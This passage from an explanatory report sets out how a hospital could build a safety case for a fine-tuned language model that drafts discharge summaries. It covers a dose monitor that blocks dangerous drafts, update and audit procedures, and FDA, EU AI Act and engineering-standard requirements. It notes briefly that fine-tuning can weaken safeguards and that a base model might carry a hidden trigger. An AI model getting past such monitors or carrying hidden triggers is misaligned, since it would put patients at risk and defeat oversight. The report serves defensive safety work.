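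Thirty commands can show that such failures happen but not how often, as Feakins and colleagues acknowledge. All four models are now old, and faster ones would reduce the delays. The models agreed with a simple keyword program in only 57% to 70% of cases, but this is a poor measure of their accuracy because the keyword program itself responded to "Please speed up" with a lane change.

The missing monitor is a more lasting problem than the delays. When the driver remarked that the vehicle in front was "weird", three models changed lanes and GPT-5.2 adjusted the speed. A monitor with good sensors could detect that the next lane was empty, but not that the driver wanted to move into it. The car also has no equivalent of the hospital summary tool's safe state, in which the tool refuses to answer and causes a delay, because refusing to stop may cause a crash.

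### Hazards over the tool's whole life

Many recent safety cases concern the most advanced general models rather than hospital tools. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins and colleagues object that this work uses the method's name but leaves out much of its content. They say that developers typically start such a case once the model is finished, and argue that tests have found no dangerous behaviour. Traditional safety engineers look for hazards from before design begins until the system goes out of service, and change the design in response. The paper gives the example of aircraft, which are safe because of decisions made throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

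The criticised papers contain a partial reply. Clymer and colleagues, whose framework much of this work builds on, say that they deliberately focus on deployment decisions and that developers could adapt the framework to decisions about further training. Other papers do mention steps during development, although Feakins and colleagues find the treatment too brief. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects more fundamentally that writing safety cases encourages bad reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk from the start.

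Lee and colleagues defend new methods on different grounds. Classical hazard analysis assumes that engineers have specified what the system does, but developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training it, so no list of hazards drawn up at the start can be complete. This is a good reason to repeat the analysis, but not to omit it. Lee and colleagues propose that developers update the safety case with each round of testing and with results from use, which is close to what Feakins and colleagues want. Neither paper tests whether its approach makes a system safer. Feakins and colleagues give an illustrative argument, and the case study by Lee and colleagues concerns a government system for evaluating tenders.

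Aviation gives some reason to take hazard analysis seriously. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to check software against its safety requirements. The failures came from the requirements themselves, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. The hospital could make the same kind of mistake if it proved its monitor correct but never asked what happens to the drugs a patient takes at home.

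In HAZOP, an established technique, analysts ask what would happen if each output were late, wrong or absent. A late summary might reach the family doctor after the patient's first visit, so the monitor's own delays are a hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest additional questions for AI, such as what would happen if the output were biased. They also cite an analysis by Jatho and colleagues of a machine-learning system that monitors drug prescriptions. Jatho and colleagues examined the people and organisations around the software as well as the software itself, and found hazards that nobody had recognised before.

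The hospital's work begins with choosing a base model. It cannot influence how the developer trained that model, a limitation that Feakins and colleagues emphasise in their study of vehicles, but it can record why it chose the model and which risks came with it. A hazard log should then list each danger, the control for it, the evidence that the control works and the person responsible. The log should also cover the tool's retirement, because if the hospital switches it off after five years, some doctors may never have written a discharge summary without it.

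Once the tool is in use, measurements called safety performance indicators can show that a sub-claim is failing before a patient is hurt. The monitor provides a useful one with almost no extra work, because the dangerous doses it blocks measure the model's error rate. If it blocks them in 3 drafts out of 100, the claim that the model writes a dangerous dose in fewer than 1 draft in 100 is false, even if the monitor caught every wrong dose.

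Correcting each fault as it appears may achieve less than the hospital expects. Bloomfield and Rushby compare a system that has 100 serious faults, each appearing once in 100 million uses, with one that has 100,000 faults, each appearing once in 100 billion. Both systems fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, engineers would have seen nearly all the faults in the first system but only about 1% of those in the second. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that language models resemble the second system.

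### What an update undoes

A safety case applies to one configuration, and the hospital may not control when that configuration changes. Lee and colleagues note that companies may update the models they host without telling the organisations that use them. An open-weight model has an advantage because its file stays the same until the hospital replaces it. Adelard advises against models that keep learning during use. Operators would have to show that every possible change in behaviour was safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. The summary tool should therefore not learn automatically from doctors' edits.

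The table shows what happens to each part of the case when the hospital fine-tunes the same base model again or moves to a new one.

| Part of the case | Same base model, new fine-tuning | New base model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard log | Review it | Review it, looking for new kinds of error |
| Record of the base model | Stands | Falls |
| Checks on the fine-tuning data | Stand for unchanged records | Stand, if the hospital reuses the data |
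| Measured error rates and safeguards | Fall | Fall |
| Proof of the dose monitor | Stands, if the format of the list is unchanged | Stands on the same condition |
| Thresholds for probes and statistical filters | Fall | Fall |
| Trials of doctors' review | Repeat them, because the errors may look different | Repeat them |
| Record of safe use | Starts again | Starts again |

An update requires much less testing because the monitor survives it. Before any new tests, the hospital must assume the worst about the model by setting p_A to 1. The bound is then 1 in 1,000, or 20 summaries a year before counting shared errors, which is too many. To return to 1 in 100,000, the hospital has to show again that the model makes a dangerous dose error in fewer than 1 draft in 100. That takes about 300 independent drafts without such an error, or 75 hours of a pharmacist's time at 15 minutes each. Without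 the monitor, showing 1 in 100,000 by testing would take about 300,000 drafts and 75,000 hours.

There is no such shortcut for checking the narrative. Comparing it with doctors' summaries could take thousands of summaries for every new version, so the hospital has good reason to update the model rarely. It should also keep the previous version ready, so that if the new one performs poorly, it can return to a version that already has a safety case, provided that its patients, drugs and guidelines have not changed in the meantime.

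## What regulators and auditors ask for

A hospital that writes its own safety case also judges whether it is sound, unless an outside body reviews it. In the United States the FDA could do this, but only for software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's account of the agency's August discussion paper, notes that some clinical documentation tools may fall outside that definition. The discharge-summary tool might therefore go into use without any federal review. The hospital can still use the discussion paper as a list of what a medical regulator would want to know.

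### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA states that its discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy and does not address whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Formal rules may be years away. Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and issued the key guidance years later.

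The FDA's discussion paper sorts a device's functions by what they do and by how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The first scale runs from general information, through information that directs an action, to actions under a clinician's supervision and then fully autonomous actions. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, gives some of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk. Telling someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high risk, even though the device only provides information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is lower risk than autonomously ordering clot-dissolving drugs after a stroke.

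The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the risk. A medication list might count as directing an action because it tells a patient what to take, even though the tool only copies it from the record. Lenz compares the two scales to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, because fewer people can catch an error as a device becomes more autonomous. Covington points out that the paper does not specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes.

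Developers would test the finished device with its prompts, documents and guardrails in place. The first stage, benchmarking, consists of many tests away from patients, covering up to ten abilities. Several suit the hospital's tool well. They include arithmetic, such as unit conversions and doses that depend on weight or kidney function, and consistency when testers repeat a case, reword it or reorder the inputs. False confidence about outdated information would count as a safety failure. Graders, including any language model used as one, should be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer.

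The second stage is clinical confirmation, for which the FDA describes five methods. The last column of the table applies them to the hospital.

| Method | What happens | For the discharge-summary tool |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes real inputs from past patients | It drafts summaries of last year's admissions |
| Shadow deployment | The device runs during normal care, but its outputs do not affect care | It drafts summaries of current stays that only the test team reads |
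| Standardised patient interactions | Trained actors play patients | Of little use, because patients do not talk to the tool |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the device's outputs on real cases | Doctors and pharmacists mark drafts against charts |
| Prospective study | The device is part of care under a study plan, sometimes with random assignment | Some wards use the tool and others write by hand |

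Not every device would need a prospective study. For the hospital, shadow deployment followed by adjudication would reveal most wrong entries, but only a study of the device in use would show how many of them doctors correct. The FDA has not set the number of cases and asks for advice on it. It also suggests comparing open-ended outputs with the consensus of a clinical panel or with "a median clinician in practice". The San Francisco comparison of discharge summaries showed that such a test can need thousands of documents when serious errors are rare.

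### Monitoring, changes and master files

After release, a manufacturer might repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics strongly supports accepting more uncertainty before release in exchange for this monitoring, because a pre-release study tests only one version on one population, and its cost can bankrupt a small company. Innolitics sells its services to these companies, but its point about versions is sound. Lenz doubts that the FDA will accept this trade, since the agency has offered something similar for other devices but has been reluctant to follow through. This monitoring may also require new legal powers.

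Sampling finds frequent errors but often misses rare ones. If independent clinicians read 50 of the hospital's drafts a week, they would need more than 11 years to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 10,000 drafts, and patients would be exposed to that error throughout.

A new prompt or search method can alter a model's outputs as much as new weights can. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's options for handling changes range from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to authorisation before the change takes effect. A middle option is a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them, and the FDA approves the plan in advance. Such a plan could cover yearly fine-tuning on new summaries from the same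 wards, but would be much harder to write for a base model that another company may update without notice.

The developer of a base model could also submit a voluntary master file, a confidential dossier that the FDA keeps. Hall Render lists possible contents, including the model's architecture, the provenance of its training data, known failures, results for different patient groups, and a commitment to announce updates. A device maker with the developer's permission could refer to the file in its own application without seeing the contents. The file would not clear the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove its product safe. The FDA acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose. The hospital has even less to gain from a master file if its tool is not a device, because it would have no application to cite the file in.

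### What clearance has meant so far

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* puts the number of authorised AI devices at about 1,450, and later press counts exceed 1,500. Most reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route can require much less clinical evidence than approval of a new drug, so a hospital cannot infer from an "FDA-cleared" label that patients did better with the product.

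At least one authorised device contains a language model. According to Innolitics, the FDA cleared UpDoc's product, which holds conversations with patients, on 23 December 2025. Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, with a clinician supervising. This resembles the design Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, which keeps the language model away from the decision that could hurt someone.

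### Who answers for an error

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA had received more than 500 comments by the autumn. Much of the industry accepts the idea of judging risk by activity and consequence but wants limits on how the FDA uses it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks for objective criteria with worked examples, because two manufacturers could otherwise place the same product in different parts of the grid. It also warns that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design around the categories instead of the risk. The Chamber would drop the term "competency" and test defined tasks. Testing defined tasks is the better approach for discharge summaries because models' abilities are so uneven.

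Telehealth companies object to the usual comparison with an attentive doctor. They argue that the FDA should compare a device with the care a patient would realistically get, which in some rural areas means a wait of months or no care at all (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). This is a reasonable standard for a triage tool there. It doesn't make the discharge-summary tool easier to justify, because the realistic alternative to that tool is a summary by the doctor who treated the patient.

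Hospitals and doctors mostly want manufacturers to check these tools. In an earlier round of comments, the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) asked for risk-based monitoring standards for vendors and developers. MedTech Dive reported that many hospitals lack the resources to evaluate the tools themselves. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach and avoid monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk.

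The dispute over monitoring is partly about liability. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the American Medical Association (AMA) called in November for laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. The AMA wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose performance data. It also wants hospitals and insurers to be liable for harm from products they require doctors to use. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA has also criticised indemnification clauses, which can move the cost of a claim from one party to another.

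In an Alabama case involving a death and a tool that screens for heart abnormalities, the software developer was not held liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. If other courts follow this reasoning, a developer can avoid liability through a licence term, while the doctor is held responsible for errors that doctors in experiments have often missed. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, however, told Axios that courts around the country are increasingly holding companies responsible for what their systems do.

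The hospital in this example downloads the base model, chooses the fine-tuning data and requires its doctors to use the result, whereas both sides of this argument usually assume that a vendor sells the tool to the hospital. Under the AMA's principles, the hospital would be responsible for errors both as the developer and as the organisation that required the tool, and it would probably have no vendor to share the cost with.

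### European duties for organisations that fine-tune

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, places most duties on an AI system's provider. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under their own name. Use inside the provider's own organisation counts, so the hospital would be the provider of its tool. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess under European device law. A tool that only rearranges the record may not count as high-risk, but one that informs treatment decisions probably would.

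Article 10 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document where their data came from, why they were first collected, how they were labelled and cleaned, and what assumptions were made. Providers must also look for biases and gaps. The training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. They must also reflect the setting where the system will be used. For the hospital, this would mean documenting the clinics, dates and corrections behind its summaries, and either explaining why 200 paediatric admissions are enough or excluding children.

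An organisation that starts from somebody else's system can become a provider in three ways under Article 25:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk. Turning a general chatbot into a diagnostic tool would be an example.

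The Act treats the underlying model separately from the system. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission proposed that a company which modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider of that model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token. Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, therefore took

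6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ operations

and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. If the hospital trains once on 20,000 summaries and charts of 3,000 tokens each, it uses about 2.9 × 10¹⁸, some 80,000 times less. Even the 99 gigabytes of text in the Seoul project, at four bytes per token, come to only about half a percent of the threshold. Hospitals will almost never become providers of the model, but they can easily become providers of the system.

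The compute threshold is a poor guide to risk, since an hour of fine-tuning on a small dataset can weaken a model's safeguards. However, under the guidelines it determines who documents the model, and the duties for high-risk systems apply regardless of how much compute is used.

Duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. For high-risk systems, the original Act set deadlines of August 2026 for stand-alone uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. On either timetable, Article 10 does not yet bind the maker of an AI medical device. A hospital that starts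 collecting data now should still follow it, because nobody can reconstruct years later why a clinic's summaries were left out.

### Aviation and the engineering standards

Aviation regulators ask for more control over training data than medical ones do. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. An applicant first defines the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the model will work, such as weather, light and types of runway. It must then show that the data cover this domain completely and representatively. It must also keep the test data separate and trace each requirement through the data to the trained model. EASA calls this process learning assurance.

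A company that trains a runway detector on its own images can do this, but one that fine-tunes a language model can do it only for the last and smallest part of the training. The guidance therefore leaves an adapted model with much the same problem that Khlaaf and colleagues raised about military systems.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers AI from the perspective of functional safety, the engineering of systems that must work correctly to prevent harm. It is a technical report with no requirements, so a product can't comply with it. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I technology can be developed and reviewed under existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that provide the missing evidence. For Class III, no known set of methods provides it. The report also classifies systems by how they use AI, ranging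 from AI that makes decisions within a safety function to AI that can't affect safety because other components separate it from anything dangerous.

An adapted language model that sets doses would be hard to classify as anything but Class III. The dose monitor is conventional software and needs no new class.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) sets requirements for AI in road vehicles. It supplements two car standards, one on malfunctions and one on functions that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. A developer has to derive safety requirements for the AI from the hazards of the whole vehicle, and treat the dataset as an engineered part with its own specification, safety analysis, verification and maintenance. The developer also has to write an assurance argument and keep evaluating the system on the road. If hitting pedestrians at night is a hazard, for example, the data specification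 should state how many images of pedestrians at night are needed and in what conditions. A hospital could specify its summaries in the same way, by drug, ward and age group.

### An audit of the hospital's model

The requirements in these documents can be combined into a procedure for auditing a fine-tuned model, though no single document gives one. The auditor should be independent of the team that built the tool.

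1. **Fix the version.** The auditor records the hash of the weights, the prompt, the settings for choosing tokens, the search program and its documents, and the monitor's rules. The audit covers this combination only. The auditor then compares the hashes with those on the ward's server, because the team may have tested a different version from the one in use.

2. **Inspect the fine-tuning data.** The auditor draws a random sample from every clinic, checks each statement against the chart, and searches for sentences that recur across patients. If pharmacists have corrected the data, the auditor samples both the summaries they changed and those they left alone. The auditor also checks that no patient appears in both the training and the test data.

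3. **Repeat the tests on unseen cases.** The auditor chooses charts from after the last training date and keeps them from the development team. About 300 independent drafts without a dangerous dose would support a rate below 1%. If the auditor finds several where the hospital reported none, the hospital's test set or its marking was faulty.

4. **Compare with the base model.** Both models draft from the same charts with the same documents. The auditor also puts the same safety questions to both, since fine-tuning can weaken safeguards.

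5. **Review the incident logs.** The auditor reads the blocked lines, doctors' corrections and complaints from family doctors, and follows several cases from the first report to the repair.

6. **Set the triggers for a new audit.** The hospital and the auditor agree on these before the tool goes back into use.

The comparison in step 4 depends on the charts where only one of the two models makes a serious error. Suppose that in 1,000 charts, the base model alone makes a serious error on 15 and the adapted model alone on 7. If the models were equally reliable, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 13% of the time, so the auditor should report that the benefit of fine-tuning is unproven.

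Incident logs never contain every incident, but comparing two separate sources gives a rough estimate of how many are missing. Suppose doctors reported 12 errors in a month's drafts, and a pharmacist who reviewed the same drafts found 20, including 6 that the doctors had reported. The pharmacist found half of the doctors' reported errors. If the pharmacist also found half of all errors, there were 40 in total, and 14 appear on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because doctors and pharmacists tend to notice the same obvious errors.

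Reasonable triggers would look like this:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| New base model or new fine-tuning | Full audit before use |
| New prompt, settings or search program | Repeat steps 1, 3 and 4 |
| New rule in the monitor | Test the monitor again; the results for the model's own drafts stand |
| New ward or patient group | Test on that group's charts before the tool drafts for it |
| The monitor blocks dangerous doses in more than 1% of a month's drafts | Stop using the tool until the team finds the cause |
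| A dangerous error reaches a family doctor | Search past summaries for the same error, then repeat the steps that should have caught it |
| A year with none of these | Repeat step 3 on recent charts |

A numerical trigger has to allow for chance. The hospital produces about 1,667 drafts a month, so it takes 17 cases in a month to cross the 1% limit. If the true rate is 0.5%, that would happen by chance about once in 15 years. If the true rate is 0.9%, false alarms would come every few months, and staff would soon treat them as routine.

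### What only the base model's developer can supply

With an open-weight model, the auditor can run the base version, check its hash and repeat the hospital's fine-tuning. The auditor still cannot establish what text the developer trained on, what the developer's filters removed, or whether the training data included the public exam questions in a benchmark. The auditor also cannot rule out a hidden trigger or learn which failures the developer found in its own tests but did not publish.

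A model that the developer runs on its own servers is harder to audit. The auditor has no model file to hash, and so has to take the developer's word that a version name still refers to the same model as last month. Asking the same questions every night may reveal a change but can't rule one out.

European law will fill some of these gaps. Developers of general-purpose models, including open-weight models, have to publish a summary of their training content, and the Commission's template includes a list of the largest web domains they crawled. An auditor could learn from this that a developer used a particular medical forum, but not which posts it used or whether their advice was right. A contract can also provide for a fixed version, notice before any update and access to the developer's test results, but a hospital that downloads free weights usually has no such contract. The auditor should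 list each claim accepted on the developer's word as an assumption in the safety case, next to the control that would protect a patient if the claim were false.
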